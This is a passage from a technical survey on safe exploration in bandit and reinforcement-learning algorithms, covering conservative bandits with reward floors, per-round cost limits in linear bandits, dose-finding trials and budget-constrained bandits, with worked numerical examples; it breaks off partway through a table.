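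This small difference has a large effect on the learned reward. The Bradley–Terry model fits a label $\mu$ best when the two clips differ in total reward by $\ln\big(\mu/(1-\mu)\big)$. This is about 1.1 for a label of 0.75, but no finite difference is enough for a label of 1, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove only that safety answers influence the reward more strongly during training, and don't bound the number of violations.

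The agent learned from 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes with reasons and 62 without. In ten test drives, the agent trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than two versions trained on preferences alone ($p=0.004$ and $p=0.02$). It also earned less reward than the version that let people call a tie ($p=0.006$), because it slowed down for bends that the others took at speed.

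The method also limits the harm done during learning. The researchers first built a simulator from 600 recorded drives, and the person drove in it for about five minutes to produce the clips. The agent made no mistakes on the real track while it was learning, whereas a conventional agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. But the recordings had to include some unsafe driving, or the simulator couldn't have shown what leaving the road looks like.

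Asking for reasons also made the agent less sensitive to careless answers. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, its time on the grass stayed near the minimum, while the two versions that didn't ask for reasons got much worse. But if both clips are unsafe, the method records a tie, so brushing the kerb counts the same as driving across a field. Those answers can't help an agent that has to choose between two violations pick the less serious one.

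## Staying close to a trusted default

People who cannot write down or demonstrate a rule may still have a default way of doing things that works. Conservative bandits use this default as a baseline. The agent may try other actions as long as its total reward does not fall far below what the default would have earned.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose engineers have spent years refining its website. The manager suspects that other content would earn more, but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point while an agent finds out. If the default earns $\mu_0$ per round on average, and the agent's choice in round $s$ earns $\mu_{a_s}$, the constraint is

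$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t.$$

The right-hand side is the reward floor, and $\alpha$ is the share of the default's reward that the agent may risk, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. Because the floor applies at every moment, the agent can offset a bad round only with surplus it has already built up.

### Propose, check, fall back

The main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

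1. For each action, compute the highest and lowest plausible mean reward given the data so far.
2. Propose the action with the highest plausible reward.
3. Add up the lowest plausible rewards of all actions taken so far and of the proposed one. This is the worst plausible total.
4. If that total is at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0t$, take the proposed action. Otherwise, play the default.

Falling back is always safe, because each default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the agent's surplus above the floor.

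Suppose the default on the family account is a documentary with a mean rating of 0.5, and $\alpha=0.1$. The floor rises by 0.45 per evening, so each documentary adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untried film might be rated 0, so each one uses up 0.45. After 100 documentaries the surplus is 5, which is enough for 11 untried films. After those 111 evenings, the guaranteed total is still 50 and the floor is 49.95. A twelfth untried film would raise the floor to 50.4, above the guaranteed total.

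The agent can show its first untried film on the tenth evening, after nine documentaries, rather than waiting 100 evenings. At first, each further trial requires another nine documentaries. With four alternatives, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tighter of the two confidence intervals that Wu and colleagues give, a film with a true mean of 0.6 typically needs about 50 ratings before its lowest plausible mean rises above zero. After about 800, that lowest value exceeds 0.45, so showing the film adds to the surplus. Step 3 also applies the latest estimates to past evenings, so the agent gets credit for early trials that turn out to have been good.

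### The price of the floor

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round, and its regret against the best action is

$$R(T)=O\!\left(\sqrt{KTL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of alternatives and $L$ is a slowly growing factor that also depends on $\delta$. The first term is the usual cost of learning and the second is the price of the floor. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20, and it doubles if either $\alpha$ or the default's value halves.

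The default's value matters because the noise in the ratings doesn't shrink with it. If the default earns very little, the agent needs many more trials to tell an action that earns slightly more than the default from one that earns nothing. The default's value doesn't affect how many worthless rounds the agent can take, since 100 default rounds allow 11 of them whatever the default earns.

A simpler approach is to play the default until the surplus covers everything an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose over the whole run. This multiplies the regret by a factor on the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it.

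No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on $\mu_0$ and $T$, any algorithm that respects the floor in expectation has, for some set of mean rewards, an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\},$$

with constants rounded. This holds even if the agent only has to be above the floor in the final round. Checking it in every round therefore doesn't worsen the worst-case rate, but it can still hurt in practice. In their simulations, an algorithm that only had to meet the floor at the end had very low regret because it explored early, when it also fell below the floor.

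The constraint adds less regret when the default is nearly optimal, because falling back on it then loses little reward. A more detailed version of the regret bound accounts for this, but its constants are large. In one simulation with $\alpha=0.1$, the default had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, the part of the bound due to the constraint exceeds 5,000, although always playing the worst action would give a regret of only 2,000. In the simulation itself, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

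### When rewards can change arbitrarily

Wu and colleagues also study an adversarial version, in which the alternatives' rewards can follow any sequence between 0 and 1 while the default's reward stays fixed. The extra regret from the floor then grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 in the example, instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20.

The square comes from how long the surplus takes to build up. With stable rewards, the agent can soon rule out a bad action, so its losses from that action almost stop growing. An adversary can make a good action bad at any time, so the surplus has to cover the underlying algorithm's worst-case regret, which grows roughly like $c\sqrt t$ for some constant $c$. A surplus of $\alpha\mu_0t$ catches up with that regret only when $t$ reaches $c^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could avoid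 this.

The total shortfall that a percentage floor permits grows with the number of rounds. With a default worth 0.5 per round and $\alpha=0.1$, it reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, instead limit the expected shortfall to 1 over the whole run, even against an adversary. Tor Lattimore had already shown that such a constant limit is impossible if the default is a single action and the agent must also have sublinear regret against every other action. The limit is possible if the default chooses at random and gives every action some minimum probability, because playing the default then provides information about all the actions.

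In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the default could be choosing each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. The agent starts close to this default and shifts weight to its learned strategy as evidence accumulates that it could win more by departing from the default. Its expected loss never exceeds a constant, but against an opponent who favours one move its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. However, its regret bound grows with the inverse of the smallest probability the default assigns to any action, so the guarantee is poor if the default gives some action a very low probability.

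*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) relaxes this condition for choices made of several parts, such as a route made of roads. The default must use every road with some probability, but it can leave out some routes, even the best one. The algorithm's expected loss relative to the default grows only logarithmically. Its regret relative to the best fixed route is about $\sqrt T$ when an adversary sets the delays, and far smaller when delays are stable and one route is best. It requires no advance information about which case applies. If the default leaves out some roads, a logarithmic limit on losses relative to it can force regret of order $T/\log T$, which means the agent learns almost nothing useful.

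### Contexts and an uncertain default

On a real family account, both the default film and the best alternative depend on who is watching. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the floor to linear contextual bandits in which all actions share the same unknown weights. Its algorithm, CLUCB, uses the same propose-and-check procedure. It calculates the worst plausible total using the single set of plausible weights that gives all its exploratory choices the lowest combined reward. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst for each choice separately.

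Sharing weights lets the agent learn about untried actions, so it needs the default only a limited number of times. According to the proof, that number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha r_l\,(\Delta_l+\alpha r_l)}$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features, $r_l$ is the least the default ever earns and $\Delta_l$ is the smallest gap between the default and the best action. (The printed theorem omits the factor $\alpha r_l$.) For a fixed failure probability, the price of caution therefore doesn't grow with $T$. In simulations with 100 actions, CLUCB never fell below the floor, whereas the ordinary linear algorithm was often below it during the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

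Confidence sets are hard to construct for non-linear models such as neural networks. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, therefore add a safety margin to the model's predicted total cost and require the sum to stay within $1+\alpha$ times the default's total cost. The margin can be very large. After 100 exploratory rounds, with $\delta=0.05$ and the smallest prediction error the theorem allows, it is about 371, although those rounds can't have cost more than 100 in total. If the default costs 0.5 per round and $\alpha=0.1$, the agent would have to play the default for more than 6,000 rounds to offset the margin. Deb and colleagues nevertheless report that their algorithms clearly outperformed earlier ones on real-world data.

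The default's own value may also be uncertain. Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues handle this by comparing the lowest plausible value of the agent's choices with the highest plausible value of the default's. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, shows that such comparisons can be needlessly cautious. Suppose the proposed action is identical to the default, and both plausibly earn between 0.4 and 0.6. With $\alpha=0.1$, comparing their separate bounds means comparing 0.4 with $0.9\times0.6=0.54$, so the action is treated as a risk. But the two actions must earn the same, so the proposed one exceeds its floor by at least $0.1\times0.4=0.04$.

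Cheng's algorithm bounds the difference directly. A second version also rechecks all past decisions with the latest data. The table shows the share of rounds in which each agent fell back on the default, over 200 rounds after 20 past observations.

| How the agent checks the floor | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the default only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
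| Bound on the difference, with rechecking | 0.5% | 12.1% |

None of these agents fell below the floor in expected reward, while an unconstrained agent did so in 16.4% of runs in the right-hand setting. The right-hand column also shows that an agent learns little about other options from long experience with a default.

### Actual rewards and single rounds

All the floors so far apply to expected reward. But a start-up with debts to pay needs actual income, and may not tolerate even a small probability of failure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) guarantees with certainty that the rewards received will meet a floor. Before each exploratory action, the algorithm adds up the rewards received so far, counts the next reward as zero, and checks whether the total would still meet the floor.

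This stronger guarantee is in one way easier to provide, because the agent observes its past rewards directly and doesn't need to estimate them. In simulations with 24 to 144 alternatives, the algorithm played the default less often than Conservative UCB and had lower regret. The regret added by the constraint is again independent of $T$. However, the default's reward must be known, as with a bank deposit, or at least lie within a known range above zero, which rules out a documentary that some viewers rate 0.

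In some settings, such as that of *SHPRR* (2026), the agent can never play the default policy to recover from losses. It must look for the best action while keeping its total shortfall against that existing policy within a fixed budget. Returning to the default may also fail to help when actions affect later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that exploration can leave an agent in a state where even the default policy earns little for a while.

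A cumulative floor lets high rewards in some rounds offset low rewards in others, which is hard to justify if each round is a different patient. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires every action to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the default's, so the agent can no longer use earlier gains to offset a risky trial. If each film's mean rating were unrelated to the others', the agent could never show an untried film, because it would have no evidence that the film met the floor.

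Moradipari and colleagues avoid this deadlock by assuming that rewards are linear and that actions can be blended, as doses can. When the agent has too little information, it plays the default with a random change small enough to stay above the floor. In one simulation with a default reward of 0.5 and a floor of 0.4, these altered defaults earned about 0.475. Once the agent has learned enough from them, it uses Thompson sampling among the actions that are safe under every plausible set of weights. Its regret grows at the same rate as in ordinary linear Thompson sampling, and the number of altered defaults grows only logarithmically with $T$. But that number can grow with $1/\alpha^4$, so halving $\alpha$ may multiply it by 16.

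*Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) extends per-round floors to agents that choose several actions at once. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) extends them to related tasks that share a learned representation. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) sets the floor on the average reward of a network of agents, so one agent can do badly in a round as long as the average stays above the floor.

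There is little evidence from practice. The experiments of Wu, Kazerouni, Du, Moradipari, Cheng and their colleagues all use simulated rewards, and Cheng notes that live retail traffic remains untested. Wu and colleagues describe A/B testing, which sends a small share of visitors to a new version, as standard at internet companies. If that share is 10%, the company knows without any confidence bounds that it can't lose more than about 10% of its revenue, even if the new version earns nothing. The difficulty is deciding when to stop the test, which a conservative bandit never has to do.

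### Putting the floor on a different signal

A reward floor protects performance but doesn't rule out any particular action. Suppose the recommender shows the thriller, which the child rates at 0.9 and the parents object to. Each showing adds 0.45 to the recommender's surplus, enough to offset another film that earns nothing. The floor also leaves the agent's goal unchanged, because the action with the highest reward always satisfies the floor. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) notes that a constraint based on a default policy is generally "aligned" with the learning goal, while other constraints may not be.

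The floor can instead apply to a second signal, separate from reward and with its own unknown weights, a case Moradipari and colleagues also analyse. For the family account, this signal could be the parents' verdict, 1 for suitable and 0 for unsuitable, with a default that always scores 1. A cumulative floor with $\alpha=0.1$ would still prohibit unsuitable films poorly, since it would allow 11 of them after 100 suitable ones. A per-round floor would require every film to have an expected score of at least 0.9.

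This would work only if the parents gave a verdict after every film. The agent would also need to know the default's score, or at least a positive lower bound on it. The verdicts would have to depend linearly on features that the agent can vary gradually, an assumption that fits doses better than films.

More importantly here, the analysis also assumes that the best action scores at least as well as the default on the second signal. This assumption fails for the thriller, which has the highest rating but the lowest suitability, and this is the kind of case that calls for a behavioural constraint. When reward and suitability conflict, the agent needs a limit on a separate cost.

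## Keeping every single decision within a cost limit

In a drug trial, a higher dose may relieve more symptoms but also cause more side effects. Giving later patients a lower dose doesn't undo the harm to an earlier one, so the limit on side effects has to hold for every patient, including the first, whom the agent treats before it has any data on how harmful the drug is.

Most work on this problem uses a linear model. An action is a vector $x$ of $d$ features, and choosing it yields a reward and a cost,

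$$R_t=\theta^{\top}x_t+\text{noise},\qquad C_t=\mu^{\top}x_t+\text{noise},$$

where the agent knows neither $\theta$ nor $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must keep the mean cost $\mu^{\top}x_t$ at or below the limit $\tau$ in every round. The comparator for regret is the best action within the limit.

Suppose an agent chooses the dose of a single drug, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the cost measures the drug's toxicity. The full dose has a mean cost of 0.3, the limit is 0.4, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent knows the limit and the noise level, but it knows only that the full dose's mean cost is at most 1.

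### Where a safe start comes from

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the agent knows one action $x_0$ that is available in every round and has a cost $c_0$ below the limit $\tau$, so its first choice can be safe. The initial margin is $\tau-c_0$.

Sometimes the problem supplies a safe baseline. A zero dose causes no side effects, and in the example any dose up to 0.4 is also safe, since its mean cost can't exceed $0.4\times1$. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) start from this kind of baseline. Their agent knows an upper bound on the size of the unknown parameter vector, so it can compute a region of small actions that must be safe.

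A safe baseline is useful only if the agent can move from it to other actions. As with per-round reward floors, the agent can't safely try a film whose cost is unrelated to that of any film it knows. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require that the agent be able to take any blend of the safe baseline and another available action.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB, works as follows, in slightly simplified form:

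1. Estimate $\theta$ and $\mu$ by least squares from all results so far. Call the estimates $\hat\theta_t$ and $\hat\mu_t$.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence region that contains the true parameters with high probability. Its shape depends on the matrix $\Sigma_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^{\top}$, which records the actions tried so far.
3. For each available action, compute the worst plausible cost, $\hat\mu_t^{\top}x+\beta_t\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$. Keep only the actions for which this is at most $\tau$.
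4. Among those, take the action with the best plausible reward, $\hat\theta_t^{\top}x+\alpha_r\beta_t\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$.
5. Observe the reward and the cost, and return to step 1.

The term $\lVert x\rVert_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}$ is large for actions unlike any the agent has tried, which makes them more attractive in step 4 but more likely to fail the test in step 3. The factor $\beta_t$ sets the size of the regions, and $\alpha_r\ge1$ makes the agent extra optimistic about reward.

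If a larger dose always helps more, the agent chooses the highest dose that passes step 3. The table shows how that dose rises for the drug above and for a more toxic one, assuming that the estimates are exactly right and the regions extend three standard errors.

| Round | Dose if the full dose costs 0.3 | Dose if the full dose costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
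| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The agent reaches the full dose of the milder drug in round 16 and stays there. The highest safe dose of the more toxic drug is 0.8, which the agent keeps approaching but never reaches.

The safe set grows because the agent can repeat a safe dose any number of times and learn from each repetition. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies cases where each test permanently uses up some of a finite safety margin, such as a machine's tolerance for heat. The agent may then exhaust the margin before it has learned enough, and regret grows linearly for every algorithm that meets the safety requirement.

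### What the limit costs in regret

The most important distinction in the bounds of Amani and colleagues is whether the best action's cost is below the limit or exactly on it. The milder drug's best dose has a cost of 0.3, 0.1 below the limit, while the other drug's best dose is exactly on the limit. In their version of the problem, reward and cost depend on the same unknown vector through a known matrix, and the agent observes only the reward. It takes random actions from the initial safe region for the first $T'$ rounds, then follows the optimistic-pessimistic steps.

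If the best action's cost is below the limit by a known gap $\Delta$, this first phase takes on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ rounds. After that, the best action is always in the estimated safe set, and total regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. If the best action's cost equals the limit, or the agent doesn't know the gap, the bound rises to order $T^{2/3}\log T$. After $T'$ random rounds, the agent knows the boundary to within about $1/\sqrt{T'}$ and may lose that much in each later round. The total loss is about $T'+T/\sqrt{T'}$, which is smallest when $T'$ is about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the two regret bounds are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

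Amani and colleagues also describe a variant that estimates the gap as it explores and ends the first phase early if the gap is large enough. This variant lowered regret in their simulation, but they do not prove a separate bound for it.

The analysis behind the $T^{2/3}$ rate does not account for what the agent learns about the boundary after the first phase. In the right-hand column of the table, though, the dose keeps rising. Its shortfall from 0.8 shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt t$, and these losses sum to order $\sqrt T$. With many features, the difficulty is ensuring that the agent keeps testing in the direction of the best action rather than settling for a familiar safe one. LC-LUCB does this with the extra optimism factor $\alpha_r$.

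Suppose the best action $x^*$ currently fails the test in step 3 because the agent is uncertain about its cost by an amount $w$. Its worst plausible cost is then at most $\tau+2w$. The agent can still take a blend of $x^*$ and the safe baseline in which $x^*$ has a share of at least

$$\gamma=\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if the baseline earns $r_0$, the blend earns at most $(1-\gamma)(1-r_0)$ less than $x^*$. In step 4, however, the blend receives an extra bonus of at least $\gamma(\alpha_r-1)w$ for its uncertainty. This bonus covers the loss whenever

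$$\alpha_r\ \ge\ 1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

With $\alpha_r$ at this value, the agent always chooses an action that looks at least as good as the best action really is. The usual argument for optimism then applies, and with high probability regret is at most

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt T\right),$$

whether or not the best action touches the limit.

The constraint weakens the guarantee by the factor in brackets. This factor is 6 for a baseline that earns 0.5 and has a margin of 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises it to 51, because the agent can then mix only a little of any uncertain option into the baseline. If the baseline earns 0.9 with the same 0.01 margin, the factor is only 11, because relying on the baseline loses less reward.

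Some of this price is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that over a long enough run, every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret at least as large as both

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{60}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-r_0}{21\,(\tau-c_0)^2}.$$

With $r_0=0.5$ and a margin of 0.01, the expression on the right is about 238, and halving the margin multiplies it by four. If the margin is of order $1/\sqrt T$, regret can grow linearly, so the agent may learn nothing useful. The upper and lower bounds depend on the margin differently, and it is an open question whether the square in the lower bound is the right rate.

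The agent doesn't need to know the baseline's exact reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$ in advance. It can play the baseline for a while to estimate them, which adds regret of up to about $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$ times a logarithmic factor, where $\tau$ is the cost limit. If there are several limits, the bound depends on the smallest margin between a limit and the baseline's corresponding cost.

These results don't directly improve on those of Amani and colleagues, whose agent never observes the cost. Moradipari and colleagues write that their method for per-round reward floors can be modified to achieve regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in that setting.

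In simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS, an earlier method based on Thompson sampling, and both had more regret under tighter limits. But multiplying the bonus by a fixed factor makes LC-LUCB explore heavily even if the constraint turns out to matter little. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid the multiplier by splitting the choice in two:

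1. Among all actions that might be safe under the *best* plausible cost, find the one with the best plausible reward.
2. Keep its direction, but scale it down until it is safe under the worst plausible cost.

For a treatment that combines two drugs, the direction is the ratio between them and the scale is the total amount. The agent can try uncertain ratios because it is cautious about the amount. This algorithm also has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, and it did better than the fixed multiplier in simulations with looser constraints. If the best ratio beats every other by a known amount $\Delta$, a version of the algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta+\sqrt T$. Once the agent has identified the ratio, it only has to learn the scale, which is a single number, so the number of features no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$.

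### Limiting the policy instead of each action

Pacchiano and colleagues also study a looser requirement, under which only the policy's average cost must stay within the limit in each round. This makes the problem solvable for unrelated arms, because the agent can try an unknown one with a small probability. Each round, it finds the probabilities $\pi_a$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a\pi_a\,u^r_a\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_a\pi_a\,u^c_a\le\tau,$$

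where $u^r_a$ is the best plausible reward of arm $a$ and $u^c_a$ is its worst plausible cost. Some solution always uses at most two arms, so the agent can find one by checking every pair.

On the family account, the cartoon has a known cost of 0 and the limit is 0.1. An untried film could cost as much as 1, so the agent may show it with probability up to 0.1. If later data lower the upper bound on the film's cost to 0.5, the probability can rise to 0.2. With $K$ arms, the regret bound has the same factor for the baseline's margin and reward as before, multiplied by $\sqrt{KT}$ instead of $d\sqrt T$.

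In a simulation with four arms, the agent kept its expected cost within the limit and approached the best achievable reward. Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.2, closer to the baseline's cost of 0, increased its regret.

A limit on a policy's average cost can still allow a high cost in the rounds when the agent picks the uncertain arm. In a drug trial, a limit of 0.1 would let the agent give one patient in ten a dose that might have a cost of 1, as long as everyone else got nothing. This kind of limit therefore suits a company that sends notifications better than a hospital.

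The looser requirement also extends to nonlinear rewards and costs, provided the agent knows a class of functions that contains the true ones. The per-action requirement doesn't, because without blending, the agent may have no safe way to test an action that is in fact safe.

### Limiting the cost that occurs

In *Safety by Design*, Spyros Dragazis and Aldo Pacchiano (August 2026) limit the actual cost instead of its mean, in a model where a larger dose also makes the outcome less predictable. For a patient with features $X_t$ and a dose $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1,

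$$C_t=g(\alpha_t)\,\big(\mu^{\top}X_t+\xi_t\big),$$

where $g$ is a known dose-response curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\xi_t$ is noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $\kappa$. They prove that the actual cost stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$g(\alpha_t)\left(\mu^{\top}X_t+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)\le\tau.$$

For the milder drug, with $g(\alpha)=\alpha$, a mean cost of 0.3 at full dose, $\kappa=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bracket is $0.3+0.245=0.545$. The highest permitted dose is therefore $0.4/0.545$, or about 73% of the full dose, whereas a limit on expected cost would permit the full dose. The table also shows how often the cost at each dose would exceed the limit if the noise were exactly normal.

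| What the agent limits | Highest dose | Excesses with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 100% | 16% of rounds |
| Actual cost, $\delta=0.05$ | 73% | 0.7% of rounds |
| Actual cost, $\delta=0.00005$ | 54% | about 4 in a million |

The tolerated 5% applies to each round separately. If the bound were tight, the limit would be exceeded for about 50 of 1,000 patients on average. With normal noise the average would be about 7, because the condition is strict enough to cover less favourable noise as well. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit even once in 1,000 rounds below 5%, a designer can divide $\delta$ by 1,000. The last row shows the result, which is little more than half the full dose.

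The algorithm estimates $\mu$ and acts as if $\mu$ had its worst plausible value, much as LC-LUCB does. It needs no safe baseline from outside the model, because a zero dose always has zero cost. If the agent knows only that the mean cost at full dose is at most 1, it can start at 32% of the full dose.

Its regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, with a factor that grows as $\tau$ shrinks but doesn't depend on $\delta$. The comparator has to satisfy the same condition on actual cost, so regret doesn't include the benefit lost by stopping at 73% or 54% of the full dose. Someone choosing $\delta$ has to work out that loss separately.

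The model makes learning easier than it may be in practice. The agent divides each observed cost by $g(\alpha_t)$ before estimating $\mu$, and the remaining noise is the same at every dose. The agent therefore learns as much about toxicity from a hundredth of the full dose as from the full dose. In reality, the error of a blood test doesn't shrink with the dose, and patients can have headaches without taking any drug.

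In simulations with 5 and 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every limit tested. A method that limits only expected cost exceeded it in 24% of rounds at a limit of 0.1 and in 13% at a limit of 1. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the other method wasn't meant to control actual cost. The comparison covers only violations, not the reward lost through extra caution.

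They also tested the algorithm on NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. A language model turned each battery's recent history into 2,048 features. But they first fitted a linear model to about half the data and then treated that model as the truth, so the test couldn't show what happens when costs aren't linear.

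### Dose-finding trials

Early drug trials look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable side effects. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) describes such a trial as a bandit in which each dose is an arm and the agent observes whether the patient has a toxic reaction. The trial aims to recommend a dose close to the maximum tolerated one at the end and to treat as many patients as possible at that dose along the way, but neither aim limits what happens to each patient.

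The limit in these trials usually applies to the probability of a toxic reaction. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) sets it at 0.35, so about one patient in three would react to a dose right on the limit. Each simulated trial has six doses and 900 patients in 300 groups of three, which gives an agent far more data than early trials normally do. The paper repeats each trial 1,000 times and tests eight combinations of efficacy and toxicity. Its comparison methods include the traditional 3+3 design, which treats patients in threes and moves up one dose at a time if few enough react.

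Six separate doses pose the same problem as unrelated films. Researchers usually assume that toxicity rises with the dose, so the agent can infer that any dose below a safe one is also safe, but not that the next dose up is. To judge that higher dose before trying it, the agent needs an assumed curve relating dose to toxicity, or prior guesses. In the simulations, the methods that use prior information start with guesses of 2%, 6%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the six toxicity rates.

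*SDF-Bayes* (2021) deals with combinations of drugs, where it can be unclear which of two combinations is more toxic. It also describes a bandit version of its method, which keeps a set of combinations that are safe with high probability. This version accepts a more promising combination only if the remaining allowance under the toxicity limit covers that combination's worst plausible toxicity, and otherwise picks from the safe set. This is close to the fallback rule of a conservative bandit.

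Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, and too much can make it dangerously low. *ESCADA* (2021) recommends doses before meals for people with type 1 diabetes and requires glucose to stay within a range after each dose. Its safety guarantee and regret bound both hold with high probability.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) shows in a simulation why insulin dosing needs a limit that holds for every dose. The three methods it compares all learned the patient's best dose, but one broke the glucose limit on its second attempt and caused severe hypoglycaemia. Despite this, a bound on that method's average violation over a long run would have been very small.

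### When the linear model is wrong

All the guarantees for linear costs hold only if the confidence region contains the true parameters. If the cost isn't linear, no such parameters exist, so the guarantees don't apply.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of patients who received 30% of the full dose, with an average cost of 0.09. If cost is proportional to dose, the full dose costs 0.3. With noise of 0.1 and a region of three standard errors, its highest plausible cost is about 0.33, which is below the limit of 0.4, so the agent would go straight to the full dose. But if cost rises with the square of the dose, which fits the same records equally well, the full dose costs 1.0, two and a half times the limit.

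More data of the same kind would make matters worse, because the region would shrink around the wrong line and the agent would become more confident in it. The stated failure probability $\delta$ covers unlucky noise but not this kind of error. Dragazis and Pacchiano allow curved dose-response relationships and suggest estimating $g$ from earlier studies, but their agent takes $g$ as given and never checks it. Their extension to non-linear costs lets toxicity depend on a patient's features in more complicated ways, but still relies on the same known $g$.

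The insulin methods use Gaussian processes, which assume that similar doses have similar effects, not that the effects follow a straight line. This makes the methods less likely to jump from 30% to 100% based on records at 30%, but the guarantee then depends on how smooth the researchers assume the curve to be. A cruder protection is to limit how much the dose can rise at once. The 3+3 design does this without modelling the curve, so it would have tried the doses in between first.

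## Limits on totals, and constraints that change

Some limits apply to a total, unlike a limit on side effects, which has to hold for every patient. An advertiser has a budget for the month, and a clinic has a fixed stock of an expensive drug. An agent under such a limit can use more today if it uses less tomorrow.

### Budgets that run out

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the standard model. In each round the agent chooses an arm, then observes a reward and how much of each resource the arm used. Every resource has a fixed budget, and play ends once the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Time is also a resource, and each round uses one unit of it. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible before play ends.

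Suppose the parents on the family account allow ten thrillers in 100 evenings, which turns the earlier limit of 0.1 per evening into a budget. An agent that showed the thriller every evening would earn $10\times0.9=9$ before the budget ran out and play stopped. Showing only the cartoon would earn 60, and showing ten thrillers and 90 cartoons would earn 63.

With several budgets the gap can be much larger. Suppose two films each earn 1 per evening. One uses a unit of a violence budget, the other uses a unit of a budget for frightening scenes, and each budget is 50. Either film alone earns 50 before play stops, but alternating between them earns 100. With $d$ such films and $d$ budgets, the mix earns $d$ times as much as the best single film. The agent therefore has to learn the best mix of arms, not just the best arm.

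### A price that adjusts itself

A multiplier $y$, the adjustable price per unit of cost, can find the right mix:

1. Choose the arm with the highest estimated reward minus $y$ times its estimated cost.
2. Observe the reward and the cost $c_t$, and update the estimates.
3. Replace $y$ with $\max\{0,\;y+\eta(c_t-\tau)\}$, where $\tau$ is the budget per round and $\eta$ is a step size.

To see the multiplier at work, assume that the agent has already learned the ratings. The thriller then scores $0.9-y$ and the cartoon scores 0.6. With $\tau=0.1$, $\eta=0.1$ and a starting price of 0, the evenings go like this:

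| Evening | Price beforehand | Film | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Thriller | 0.09 |
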